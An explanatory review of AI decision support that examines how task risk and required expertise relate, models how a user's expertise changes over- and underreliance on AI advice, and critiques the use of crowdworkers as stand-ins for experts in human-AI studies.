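# Task risk, required expertise, and where AI decision support is deployed and tested

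## What task risk and required expertise are, and why they tend to go together

In AI decision support, an AI system gives a person a prediction, recommendation or analysis, and the person makes the decision. Hospitals use such systems to help read scans, banks use them on loan applications, and some American courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again before trial. A tenant who asks a chatbot what to do about a letter from the landlord is also using decision support, as long as the tenant decides. Under full automation, the system acts without a person making the decision. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 100 papers on people deciding with AI help. It gives the common reason for keeping a person in charge, which is that safety, ethical and legal concerns make full automation undesirable in fields like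 criminal justice and healthcare, though it adds that people working unaided can be slow and inaccurate.

Two features of a task, its risk and the expertise it requires, strongly influence who gets an AI decision support system and whom researchers should test it on. Task risk is how much harm a wrong decision can do to the user or others. Required expertise is the training a person needs to do the task well without AI. User expertise is the training the user actually has, which may fall short of what the task requires.

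| Field | Decision support | Task risk | Required expertise | User expertise, in one possible case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | An estimate of how likely a defendant is to be rearrested if released before trial | Jail for a harmless person, or a new crime | A judge's legal training and experience | A newly appointed magistrate with no criminal practice |
| Medicine | A search tool that finds past images similar to a suspected prostate cancer | A missed cancer, or needless surgery | A pathologist's specialist training | A trainee in the first year of the specialty |
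| Education | A forecast of how an applicant would do on a degree course | A capable applicant loses the place | Experience of admissions and of the subject | A temporary reader hired for the busy season |
| Finance | An estimate of how likely a borrower is to default | A debt the borrower cannot repay, or a good borrower refused | A loan officer's training in credit | The borrower, using a chatbot at home |

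An expert is a person trained in the field of the task, such as a radiologist, judge, teacher or loan officer, and a lay user is a person without that training. Whether someone is an expert depends on the task, so a radiologist with a question about an inheritance is a lay user. The target user is the kind of person the system is meant for, expert or lay. Studies often replace target users with stand-in participants who are cheaper or easier to recruit, typically crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks on online platforms.

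Reliance is the extent to which a person's decision follows the system's advice. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, as when a tool marks a healthy tissue sample as cancerous and the pathologist agrees. Underreliance is rejecting right advice, as when the sample is cancerous and the pathologist overrules the tool. Appropriate reliance means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, is one of several causes of overreliance. Lack of expertise is another, since a lay user may check a diagnosis carefully and still accept a wrong one because they don't know what would count against it.

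### The claim, and what occupational data show

Lai and colleagues write that the expertise a task requires is "often correlated with risk". In their account, high-risk tasks in law and civic life, medicine, education and finance usually require expertise. Leisure tasks such as picking films and artificial tasks such as choosing medicines for imaginary aliens carry little risk and do not usually require it. Workplace tasks range from high-risk personnel decisions to low-risk ones such as sorting email by topic.

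The link between task risk and required expertise is the authors' judgement from sorting tasks. They grouped the tasks by field, discussed the ambiguous ones until they agreed, and then described the groups. They did not score each task for harm and training and calculate a correlation. Stating the link field by field is also in some tension with their warning that a field is a poor guide to how far a finding generalizes, because each field contains tasks with drastically different properties. For example, their finance group includes guessing which of two marketing emails will do better. Their education group includes answering questions from the American law school entrance test, and a wrong answer in an experiment does not affect anyone's admission.

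If risk and required expertise go together even roughly, experiments are harder to interpret. A comparison between doctors diagnosing cancer and students picking films changes both at once, so it cannot show which one caused any difference in the results. Lai and colleagues add that experts seldom take part even when the task calls for them, and that it is unclear whether results from crowdworkers would hold for judges or doctors.

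Labour statistics allow a rough check on whether task risk and required expertise go together. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, has a measure of each. For risk, it asks workers how serious the result would usually be if they made a mistake that was not readily correctable. For expertise, it sorts occupations into five job zones by how much preparation they require. Zones 1 and 2 mean under a year and zone 5 means four years or more, according to *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026). *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) gives dishwashers and baristas as examples of zone 1, and pharmacists, lawyers and biologists as examples of zone 5.

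*Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation between measures close to these two ratings. It uses an index built from O\*NET ratings to estimate where AI would assist workers and where it would replace them. One part of the index, called criticality, averages the consequence of error with how often and how freely the worker makes decisions. Another part, called skills, is the job zone. Across occupations the two correlate at 0.127, which is distinguishable from zero but means that either score accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. A further part, which covers responsibility for outcomes and for other people's health, correlates with skills at −0.200, so jobs with more of that responsibility need slightly less training on average.

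Ratings of individual occupations show that risk and required expertise do not always go together. Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, a compilation of the O\*NET scores for 894 occupations, gives an average of 3.03 on a scale of 1 to 5. Of the 25 occupations with the highest scores, 14 are in healthcare, including family physicians, who have the highest score (4.97), and pharmacists (4.83). Many of the others are manual or technical, such as construction equipment operators (4.86), motorcycle mechanics (4.61), and workers who load tank cars, trucks and ships (4.74). O\*NET OnLine puts those loaders in job zone 2, the same zone as order clerks, who score only 1.61. University mathematics teachers (1.44) and bartenders (1.42) both score near the bottom of the scale.

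This probably counts against Lai and colleagues less than the coefficient suggests. O\*NET covers all work, including many jobs where the danger comes from heavy machinery and nobody is weighing a prediction on a screen. The correlation could be much higher among decisions made from records, images and documents. O\*NET also rates whole jobs, while the claim is about single decisions. A mathematics professor's rating of 1.44 comes mostly from lectures and marking, and would hardly reflect the week spent turning down applicants. Still, the ratings support the claim much better for medicine than for the other fields. Personal financial advisers, for example, score 3.1, about the average for all occupations.

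Required expertise also affects whether a task gets decision support or is fully automated. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI specialists rated how much human involvement a range of occupational tasks needed. The tasks they thought impossible without continuous human involvement stood out for requiring communication between people and expertise in the field. The ratings date from early 2025, and which tasks need that involvement may well have changed as AI systems have improved.

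### Why dangerous work tends to need training

The classic explanation starts with the client, who often cannot tell good work from bad. Arrow (1963) made this argument about medicine in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*. People can learn about most goods by buying them repeatedly, but severe illness is too rare for a patient to learn this way, and nobody can try out an operation in advance. The physician also knows far more than the patient about a treatment's likely effects. The patient therefore relies on a general belief in physicians' ability, and the profession has strict entry requirements to make that belief reasonable.

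Arrow next considers risk. A state can license an occupation and exclude everyone unqualified, certify the qualified and let clients choose, or do nothing. Arrow holds that the choice among these policies depends on how hard it is for clients to choose unaided and "on the consequences of errors of judgment". Where the work is easy to judge, or a bad choice has minor consequences, the case for compulsory training is weak. Surgery is hard to judge, and a bad surgeon can kill a patient. Arrow thought medicine was an extreme case but added that all professions share some of these properties.

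Leland (1979) turned the argument into a general model of markets in which sellers know the quality of their work and buyers do not. It builds on the economist George Akerlof's point that buyers who cannot tell good from bad will pay only a price that reflects average quality. At that price the better, costlier sellers leave, which lowers average quality and then the price again. Leland showed that this decline in quality occurs generally and that a minimum standard, such as a licence, helps in a number of cases. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed about the decline but found that a minimum standard may or may not be worth having, and that the decline alone does not justify licensing.

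Liability is another reason risky tasks tend to go to trained people, although neither Arrow nor Leland models it. Courts generally judge a professional's conduct against that of a competent member of the same profession, a standard an untrained person would have trouble meeting. An employer who may have to pay for a mistake therefore has a reason to assign trained people to tasks where mistakes are expensive. Arrow comes close to this point in observing that a physician's safest course is to give whatever treatment the profession currently regards as best. Liability explains less about judges, who are largely immune from suits over their rulings.

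Some of the training that professions demand has little to do with harm. Leland's model also predicts that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. In Arrow's day, barbers and undertakers needed licences, as physicians did. Arrow noted that because a licence was required for everything that counted as medical practice, physicians spent expensive hours on work, such as immunization, that needed only a small fraction of their training. In such cases, the law makes a task appear to require more expertise than it does.

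Evidence on whether compulsory training improves the work is mixed. Osborne Jackson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, describes the relationship between licensing and quality as weak, and suggests this is partly because the required qualifications have only mixed links to workers' skill. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, lists earlier studies in its *Appendix C*. Early licensing of midwives was associated with fewer deaths of mothers, while a longer education requirement for accountants had no effect on how fast they rose in their firms. Years of compulsory training are therefore a rough measure of required expertise, and the job zones share some of that weakness because they are based on what it normally takes to enter an occupation.

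### Where the link fails

If risk and required expertise always went together, two of the four cells below would be empty.

| | Little training needed | Much training needed |
|---|---|---|
| **High risk** | Calling an ambulance for someone who has collapsed; answering an eviction notice before the deadline; loading a tank car | Diagnosing cancer; sentencing; dispensing prescription drugs |
| **Low risk** | Picking a film; sorting email by topic; making coffee | Playing chess well; identifying plants from their leaves |

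The decisions about the ambulance and the eviction notice are high in risk, yet they fall to whoever happens to be there. No client hires anyone, so Arrow's and Leland's arguments don't apply, and no licence is required to decide. These decisions need little training only in their simplest form. Anyone can see that a person who has collapsed and does not respond needs an ambulance, but trained nurses can misjudge whether someone with a tight chest after a run needs one. Similarly, anyone who can read the eviction notice can send the court some reply on time, but working out whether the landlord gave valid notice takes knowledge of housing law. The harder versions require much more expertise, but the same relative or tenant still has to decide. A lay user asking a chatbot for help may be in either situation without knowing which.

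Chess and plant identification don't fit Lai and colleagues' description of leisure tasks as needing no expertise, even though both are on their list of such tasks. Playing chess well takes years of study. Researchers can use tasks like these to compare trained and untrained people without anyone getting hurt. Plant identification also shows that risk depends on how someone uses the answer, since a wrong name is harmless in a hobbyist's notebook but can lead a forager to eat a poisonous plant.

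A single field can have tasks in several cells. Lai and colleagues give the example of medicine, which includes both diagnosing cancer and annotating medical notes. Annotating notes often means coding them, which is translating them into standard categories for records and billing. Coders need training, though far less than an oncologist, and a colleague can usually correct a wrong code later.

Real requests to AI systems vary just as much in risk within a field, so the field is weak evidence of how risky any one request is. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts some 250,000 conversations by how much is at stake, and reserves the top tier for work that is irreversible or has major public, financial or legal impact. Only about 24% of the conversations on legal and financial matters reach that tier, though that is twice the share for all fields together. Personal health and lifestyle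 questions average 1.19 on a scale from 0 to 3, lower than software development at 1.37.

### Knowledge of the field and knowledge of AI

User expertise, as defined above, is training in the field of the task. Using decision support well also draws on some knowledge of AI, and a person can have one without the other. Lai and colleagues take this distinction from a framework by Harini Suresh and co-authors, which divides expertise by subject (the field or machine learning) and by kind of knowledge. Formal knowledge comes from study, instrumental knowledge is knowing how to work with something, and personal knowledge comes from experience. According to Lai and colleagues, how well someone decides with a medical support tool depends on all three kinds of knowledge about medicine and on instrumental knowledge of machine learning.

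People can know a task well without knowing how AI tools fail, and vice versa. A radiologist with twenty years of experience may catch an absurd suggestion at once, but if she has never heard that an image classifier can fail on pictures from a scanner unlike those in its training data, she may still trust the tool on pictures from such a scanner. A software engineer might suspect the scanner problem immediately but be unable to see that a particular suggestion is absurd. A study that classifies its participants only as "expert" or "lay" records just one of these two kinds of knowledge, which is why Lai and colleagues ask researchers to report participants' expertise carefully and to test systems on people with varied levels of it.

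Trust in AI is also a separate matter. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) measures skill in data science with 28 questions and willingness to hand work to AI with four, and finds that more skilled people were generally more willing to delegate (a correlation of 0.48). Some of that correlation may come from how the skill score is built, since a quarter of its questions are about how often the person already uses AI for the work. Neither score measures whether the person knows when the AI is likely to be wrong.

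## A simple model of how the user's expertise changes an AI-assisted decision

Training in the field can change an AI-assisted decision at several points, and a short formula keeps those points apart:

T = a·k + (1 − a)·r

Let T be the share of final decisions that are right, and a the chance that the advice is right, given what this user tells the system. The user ends up right with probability k when the advice is right and with probability r when it is wrong, so T = ak + (1 − a)r. Rejecting right advice (underreliance) lowers k, and accepting wrong advice (overreliance) lowers r. Suppose a pharmacist asks a tool whether pairs of drugs are safe together. The tool's advice is right 80% of the time, and she ends up right 90% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. Then T = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, so 82% of her final decisions are right.

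Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, reach the same total by adding the right advice that people accept to the wrong advice that they override. Their hypothetical example, in which the advice is right 70% of the time, shows why T alone is a poor guide to what users are doing. Users who cannot tell right advice from wrong accept half of each, so they are right 50% of the time. One redesign of the tool leads them to accept only 30% of the advice, all of it right (k = 0.43, r = 1). Another leads them to accept 90% of the advice, including everything that is wrong (k = 0.86, r = 0). Both redesigns raise accuracy to 60%.

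### How expertise changes each term

Expertise can raise a by improving the information the user gives the tool. A nurse who asks a chatbot about chest pain will probably mention that the pain spreads to the arm, but a lay user may leave this out, as members of the public have left out relevant details in trials. An accuracy figure from a test with complete, well-written questions is therefore the value of a for someone who would write such questions. If a tool reads the scan directly, its advice is the same for every user, so expertise makes no difference to a. Experts may even have a lower a because they get harder cases. A specialist clinic, for example, mostly sees patients whose own doctors were unsure.

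Expertise could raise or lower k. People who know a field can recognise right advice more easily, but they are also more willing to overrule it. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The AI alone did better than about three-quarters of them, yet giving them its assessments did not improve their accuracy on average. The researcher Alex Moehring explains that they treated the AI as less accurate than it was. Fact-checkers in another experiment also underused good advice, mainly because they overrated their own information. In a tutoring experiment, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people who had never tutored deferred to the AI more than experienced tutors did and were more accurate overall.

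*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) also reports that, in earlier research, experts discounted good advice and novices followed bad advice. It attributes this mainly to how competent people feel, which may differ from how competent they are. People who are good at a task may also be bad at using advice on it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help. Strong teams tended to reject correct advice, weak teams tended to accept wrong advice, and middling teams best balanced the two errors.

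The main argument for expertise is its effect on r, since catching a mistake usually takes some knowledge of what the answer should look like. Experts also seem to check more carefully. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, they more often reviewed the AI's output critically, while novices more often copied it.

Two experiments deliberately gave doctors wrong advice, so they come close to measuring k and r directly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The other, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), asked 20 radiology residents what to do next in 15 fictional breast cases, based on written findings and an AI estimate of the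 cancer risk. The estimate was wrong half the time.

| Participants | k | r | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 0.80 | 0.20 | *Augmentation or erosion?* |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 0.81 | 0.25 | *Augmentation or erosion?* |
| Very experienced radiologists | 0.82 | 0.46 | *Augmentation or erosion?* |
| Residents in years 1 to 3 | 0.77 | 0.45 | Dusunceli Atman and colleagues |
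| Residents in years 4 and 5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | Dusunceli Atman and colleagues |

More experienced doctors had a higher r in both experiments. Their k was about the same as their juniors' among the radiologists and higher among the residents, so neither experiment shows experts doing worse by rejecting right advice. However, all the participants were doctors, and each group of residents had only ten people.

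A low r can mean that the advice misled the user, or that the user might have got the same case wrong alone. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* separates these explanations by having nine readers assess the same scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without its advice and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Both groups did equally well on these scans without AI, so the difference in r came from how they responded to the advice.

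### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A lay user and an expert get equally good advice. The lay user accepts nearly all of it, with k = 0.95 and r = 0.10. The expert rejects slightly more of the right advice but also rejects half of the wrong advice, with k = 0.92 and r = 0.50.

| Chance that the advice is right (a) | Lay user's T | Expert's T | Accepting all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
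| 0.70 | 69.5% | 79.4% | 70% |
| 0.90 | 86.5% | 87.8% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 90.8% | 89.9% | 95% |

The lay user is 3 percentage points more likely than the expert to decide correctly when the advice is right, and 40 points less likely when the advice is wrong. The two are equally likely to be correct when right advice is 40/3, or about 13, times as common as wrong advice, which happens at a = 0.93. At higher values of a, the lay user who defers is correct more often.

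That crossing point depends on the lay user's high k, which is open to doubt. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, break k and r down further for decisions with two options. Let p be how often a person is right alone, h how often they switch to right advice after first disagreeing with it, and f how often they switch to wrong advice after first disagreeing with it. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, and if human and AI mistakes are independent, then k = p + (1 − p)·h and r = p·(1 − f). To match the invented figures, a lay user who is right half the time alone would have to have an h of 90% and an f of 80%.

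Real participants deferred to advice much less. Across ten datasets, on tasks from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews, Berger and colleagues found that people switched to right advice 34% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time. High and low performers did not differ systematically in how they used advice. At those rates, a lay user who is right 50% of the time alone has k = 0.67 and r = 0.40, and an expert who is right 80% of the time alone has k = 0.87 and r = 0.64. The expert then does better at every value of a. The crossing point exists only if lay users defer far more than experts do, which may be more true of someone who asks a chatbot because they have no idea of the answer than of a study participant who has already made a guess.

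In the last column of the table, where a = 0.90, even the expert would do better by accepting all the advice, because they lose more correct answers by rejecting right advice than they gain by catching wrong advice. With these numbers, the expert improves on the AI only when a is below about 0.86, and the lay user only when it is below about 0.67. In Berger and colleagues' data, people who received the AI's advice also did worse on average than the AI. They were right about 74% of the time and the AI 77%, which corresponds to a k of roughly 0.82 and an r of roughly 0.45.

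### When some mistakes cost more

T counts every mistake equally, but mistakes in high-risk tasks are seldom equally harmful. Suppose the tool's typical mistake is to miss a cancer, while a user who rejects right advice usually orders an unnecessary scan. If a mistake after wrong advice does ten times as much harm as a mistake after right advice, the crossing point moves from 0.93 to about 0.993. At a = 0.95, the lay user makes fewer mistakes than the expert (9.3 against 10.1 per hundred decisions), but the lay user's mistakes do about 50% more harm in total. High task risk is therefore a reason to want an expert even when the AI is very accurate, if the expert can catch the more harmful mistakes.

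The relative harm of different errors also determines whether an expert's extra knowledge matters. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) points out that information has value only when it changes what someone does. If a false alarm does five times as much harm as a missed case, a doctor should treat only when the chance of disease is above five in six. A radiologist's reading that raises the chance from 30% to 70% is very informative, but it doesn't change the decision not to treat. The paper defines the value of consulting a person as the expected loss from keeping to the AI's choice after hearing what the person thinks, and proves that this equals the usual measure of the value of information.

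They then applied the measure to five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, which gave 25 pairs of radiologist and condition. When both kinds of mistake were treated as equally bad, readings that improved the AI's prediction more generally also had more value for the decision (the correlation within each pair averaged 0.48). When false alarms were treated as five times as bad as missed cases, the same readings had no estimated value for decisions in 18 of the 25 pairs. A hospital that considers only whether its radiologists have information that the AI lacks could therefore send them many cases in which nothing they find would change the treatment.

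### What happens as the AI improves

Raising a by one percentage point adds k − r points to T. In the invented example, that is 0.85 points for the lay user and 0.42 for the expert, so better AI helps the lay user about twice as much. The expert's lead shrinks from 9.9 points at a = 0.70 to 1.3 points at a = 0.90. The lay user still accepts nine in ten of the AI's remaining mistakes, however rare they become.

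This calculation holds k and r fixed while a rises, but both would probably change. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and co-authors in which people relied too much on highly accurate AI and too little on less accurate AI. If the expert checks less carefully as mistakes become rare, and r falls from 0.50 to 0.37, the lead at a = 0.90 disappears. Experts may also lose skill. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that deferring to advice that is usually right is rational in each decision but removes the practice that builds expertise.

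A new system also may not raise a equally for everyone. If its advice is right on 95% of an expert's questions but on only 80% of a lay user's incomplete ones, T is 89.9% for the expert and 78% for the lay user. A test with expert-written questions would show only the 95%.

Averages can also hide variation between cases. Suppose half of the cases are routine, with a = 0.99, and half are unusual, with a = 0.81, so the average is still 0.90. With k and r as before, the lay user does better on the routine cases and the expert does better on the unusual ones. Giving the routine cases to the lay user and the unusual ones to the expert yields 89.1%, compared with 87.8% if the expert handles everything. To get this gain, someone must be able to identify the unusual cases before the decision, and a lay user often can't.

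Two further limits concern what k and r measure. With only two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice is right. With twenty possible diagnoses, a doctor can reject a wrong one and choose another wrong one, so r is lower than the share of wrong advice rejected. Also, a user who accepts wrong advice may still have reasoned well. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates knowing how often the AI is right from deciding well with the information at hand. A low r could come from a failure at either, or from the AI's making mistakes that nobody could have spotted. Telling users how accurate the AI is might correct their beliefs about it, but would not give them the knowledge to catch a particular mistake.

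### When stand-in participants mislead

A researcher who wants to know how doctors use a tool may have to choose between studying a few doctors and many crowdworkers. The standard error, or typical error due to chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a proportion p measured on n people. When p is near one half, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 crowdworkers and 7.1 with 50 doctors. But if crowdworkers behave differently from doctors, their result is also a biased estimate of how doctors behave, and recruiting more crowdworkers does not reduce that bias.

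The usual way to combine bias and standard error is to add their squares. By that measure, the 50 experts give the better estimate once the bias exceeds √(7.1² − 1.6²), or about 6.9 points. With 200 experts, the threshold is 3.2 points. Both thresholds assume that each person makes one decision and that the experts are typical of the target users. An estimate from 50 volunteers at one teaching hospital would also be biased.

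Whether crowdworkers are good enough substitutes for experts depends on which quantity the study estimates. In the invented example, using lay users instead of experts makes the estimate of T wrong by 9.9 points at a = 0.70, which is too much, and by 1.3 points at a = 0.90, which is tolerable. The estimate of r is wrong by 40 points in both cases. A study that uses crowdworkers could therefore estimate doctors' overall accuracy well but be badly wrong about how often they catch the AI's mistakes.

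Measuring r is hard even with the right participants. If 90% of the advice is right, about five of every 50 decisions come with wrong advice, and the standard error for r over those 50 decisions is about 22 percentage points. Researchers can include more wrong advice, as both experiments with doctors did, but doctors who keep seeing mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Small samples can also make a team look better than it is. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on seven of ten cases and a person accepts seven of its ten recommendations at random, the person will beat the AI 18% of the time.

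Many studies compare two versions of a tool. The bias cancels in these comparisons if both kinds of participant respond to the change in the same way, but they may not. If the new version explains its advice, for example, an expert can check the explanation against what they know, which could raise r. For a lay user, the explanation may only make the advice more convincing, which would lower r. Explanations would then appear harmful in a study with crowdworkers and helpful in a study with experts. According to research summarised in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), reliance depends more on whether a person can verify a claim independently than on whether the tool explains it.

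Explanations were also the subject of an influential scheme for choosing participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels at which researchers can evaluate whether people can understand a model:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** uses real users on real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses. Researchers may shorten or simplify the task to attract more experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the AI's explanations with ones that people wrote.
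- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses lay people on simplified tasks that keep the essence of the real one. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict what the model will output, or work out what would have to change for it to output something else.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses no people. Researchers score the model on a formal stand-in for clarity, such as how few factors it uses.

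Doshi-Velez and Kim regard tests with real users as the strongest evidence that a system works, and recommend the other levels of testing for narrower purposes. Lay people are cheaper and easier to find, and suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. Tests without people suit methods that earlier human studies have validated, methods that are still immature, and cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. Only tests with real users on real tasks directly estimate the formula's k and r. A lay person who correctly predicts a model's output has understood the model, but may still be unable to tell when it is wrong about a patient.

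The paper doesn't settle which features a simplified task must share with the real one, but it suggests the user's available time and experience with the task, among others. The scheme also treats lay people mainly as substitutes for experts, although many systems are now meant for lay users. A chatbot that advises tenants, for example, is meant for tenants with a real dispute. Testing it with housing lawyers would give misleading results, because they would describe the case fully and spot bad advice, which would raise both a and r. Testing it with crowdworkers imagining an eviction might also be misleading.

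### Could AI let less trained people take higher-stakes decisions?

In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, the labour economist David Autor (2024) argues that AI could enable more workers to do some of the work now reserved for doctors, lawyers, programmers and professors. Computers made information easy to get, but turning it into a decision still took expert judgement, so the gains went mostly to highly trained professionals. AI can learn from examples and support judgement itself. Autor thinks that opening expert work to more people would improve middle-class jobs and make services cheaper, but he presents this as a possibility, not a forecast.

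Autor's model for the change is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with a master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only physicians could once do. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Autor mainly credits new training, certification and changes in the law, and to a lesser extent electronic records.

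Autor's argument applies to people who already have some training. He compares AI to a YouTube video on replacing a fuse box, which is useful to someone who knows how to handle high-voltage circuits but dangerous to an amateur whose fuse box differs from the one in the video. An experienced medical worker might learn to use a new catheter with AI guidance, but an untrained adult would be in trouble once the procedure went "off script". In the formula, going off script corresponds to advice that is wrong for the case at hand, and the foundation of training that Autor requires corresponds to a sufficiently high r.

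How high r must be depends on a and on who would otherwise decide. In another invented example, a physician working alone is right 85% of the time, and a nurse using AI has a k of 0.93. To match the physician, the nurse needs an r of 0.66 if a is 0.70, but only 0.13 if a is 0.90. If the physician also uses the AI and performs like the expert in the earlier example, the nurse needs an r of 0.41 when a is 0.90. That rises to 0.49, almost the expert's own 0.50, if mistakes after wrong advice do ten times as much harm as mistakes after right advice. Autor's argument is therefore strongest where no expert is available, as in places with few doctors, and weakest where an expert with the same AI is available and mistakes are severe.

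One objection is that most of the evidence comes from tasks in which mistakes are usually easy to correct. Autor cites experiments in which AI sped up programming, and others in which it helped weaker writers and new customer service agents most. His one high-stakes example is an experiment in which AI did not improve radiologists' diagnoses. Autor concludes that doctors need training in how to use AI. That is plausible, but it would also add to the training that less expert workers need.

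Autor's later paper with Manyika, *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), emphasises how low a novice's r can be. They write that novices struggle to spot inaccuracies in fields such as legal services, and that checking every suggestion can cancel out the time saved. They add that AI may take over the tasks on which assistants and surgical residents learn. If so, it would become harder to acquire the foundation that Autor's argument depends on.

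Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, call tools of this kind "expertise-leveling". Their example is the pulse oximeter, which lets a medical technician read a patient's blood oxygen without a blood draw, a laboratory test, or a doctor or nurse to interpret it. Such tools lower costs and can raise the pay of less trained workers, but they make other workers' skills less scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore do not count them as clearly good for workers, a more qualified position than Autor took in 2024.

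A different division of work could reduce the r that less trained workers need. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides only when they disagree. Nobody has to judge the AI's advice, so the result depends on how good people are at the task itself. The procedure was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. People with low unaided accuracy gained the most, 8 points compared with 1.9 for the best performers. A junior worker could make the first judgement and an expert could settle the disagreements, which arose in 22% to 49% of cases. However, the procedure would miss any mistake that the junior worker and the AI both make, because the expert never sees that case.

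## Reviews of published studies: who has taken part

Stand-in participants can give misleading results, so it matters how often researchers use them. Lai and colleagues examined this in papers published from 2018 to 2021. They searched the proceedings of seven computing conferences, mostly on human-computer interaction and language technology, and followed up references. They included papers that tested people on a decision task and aimed to understand or improve those people's decisions, not the AI model. Their first list had over 130 papers. They report that over 80 were in scope in the methods section, but over 100 in the abstract. Their main search did not cover medical journals, which publish many studies of doctors, so the survey describes computing research better than it describes the whole field.

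Most of the studies use high-stakes tasks from justice, medicine, finance and education, but experts seldom take part. Lai and colleagues give no count of experts, but they found that studies often do not justify their choice of task or discuss how it affects who should take part.

### High-stakes topics with no stakes for participants

One reason for the mismatch is that researchers choose tasks for which data already exist. Many studies ask participants to predict whether a defendant will be rearrested, because public datasets such as COMPAS record defendants' details and what happened to them. A researcher can show anyone a defendant's age and criminal record, then check the prediction against what the defendant did. The COMPAS data concern a risk assessment tool that American courts use, and interest in the task grew after the news organisation ProPublica reported on bias in such tools.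 By contrast, Lai and colleagues found relatively little research on AI in hiring, despite public concern about it, because suitable data are scarce.

Convenient data can also distort the task. Researchers who use a popular income dataset ask whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, a threshold that Lai and colleagues call outdated and somewhat arbitrary. Predicting rearrest is only part of a bail decision, because a judge must also weigh the defendant's liberty.

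A study like this has a high-stakes topic but not the task risk of the real decision, because nothing serious depends on the participant's answer. The case closed years ago, so a wrong prediction does not affect whether anyone is jailed. The participant may lose a small bonus, whereas the press may report a judge's mistake. This matters most for research on trust, since Lai and colleagues cite an argument that researchers can only study trust where the person has something to lose.

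*Engaging with AI* (2025) tested 108 people on decisions about diabetes management. It recruited them through the online platform Prolific and screened out anyone with medical expertise in the subject. Participants earned $10.15 an hour, plus $1 if more than 75% of their decisions were correct, so bad decisions cost them at most $1. Lay participants were a reasonable choice because the researchers wanted people like the general users of health AI. But someone with diabetes would be risking their health, and would probably know more about the disease.

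Payment is often the only thing a crowdworker stands to gain or lose, and a flat fee rewards finishing quickly, however serious the subject of the task. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed how 97 papers with crowdworkers handled payment, starting from Lai and colleagues' list and adding work up to November 2023. They point out that money, rather than the importance of the decision, can become the participants' main motive. Only 52 of the papers mention a bonus, usually one that depends on performance. In one study, participants gained 5 cents for a correct final prediction and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. In 36 papers, researchers describe using pay for a purpose, mostly to make the experiment more realistic. Only 12 papers discuss how pay may have affected the results, and eight do not mention pay at all.

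### More recent counts

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, update the count for studies that measure appropriate reliance, which are most likely to yield separate estimates of k and r. They kept 22 peer-reviewed papers from 729 search results covering 2018 to 2025. In 20 of them, the participants were lay users or crowdworkers. In 45% of the papers, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Half of the papers report such limitations. The studies had 309 participants on average.

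The studies also differ from ordinary use in their design. In seven of the 22, researchers simulated the AI. Simulation lets them decide when the advice is wrong, which helps them measure r, but the mistakes may not resemble those of a real system. In 20, participants mainly made their own decision first, then saw the advice and could revise it. This shows whether the advice changed their decisions, but many real users see the advice before they have formed a view.

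Lay participants were probably the right choice in some of these studies, since five of the 22 papers concern leisure, sport or art. The 45% figure is therefore a better guide to how often participants and tasks are mismatched. The search terms also favoured computing research, so a hospital trial that counted missed cancers without using a term such as "over-reliance" would probably not have appeared in the results.

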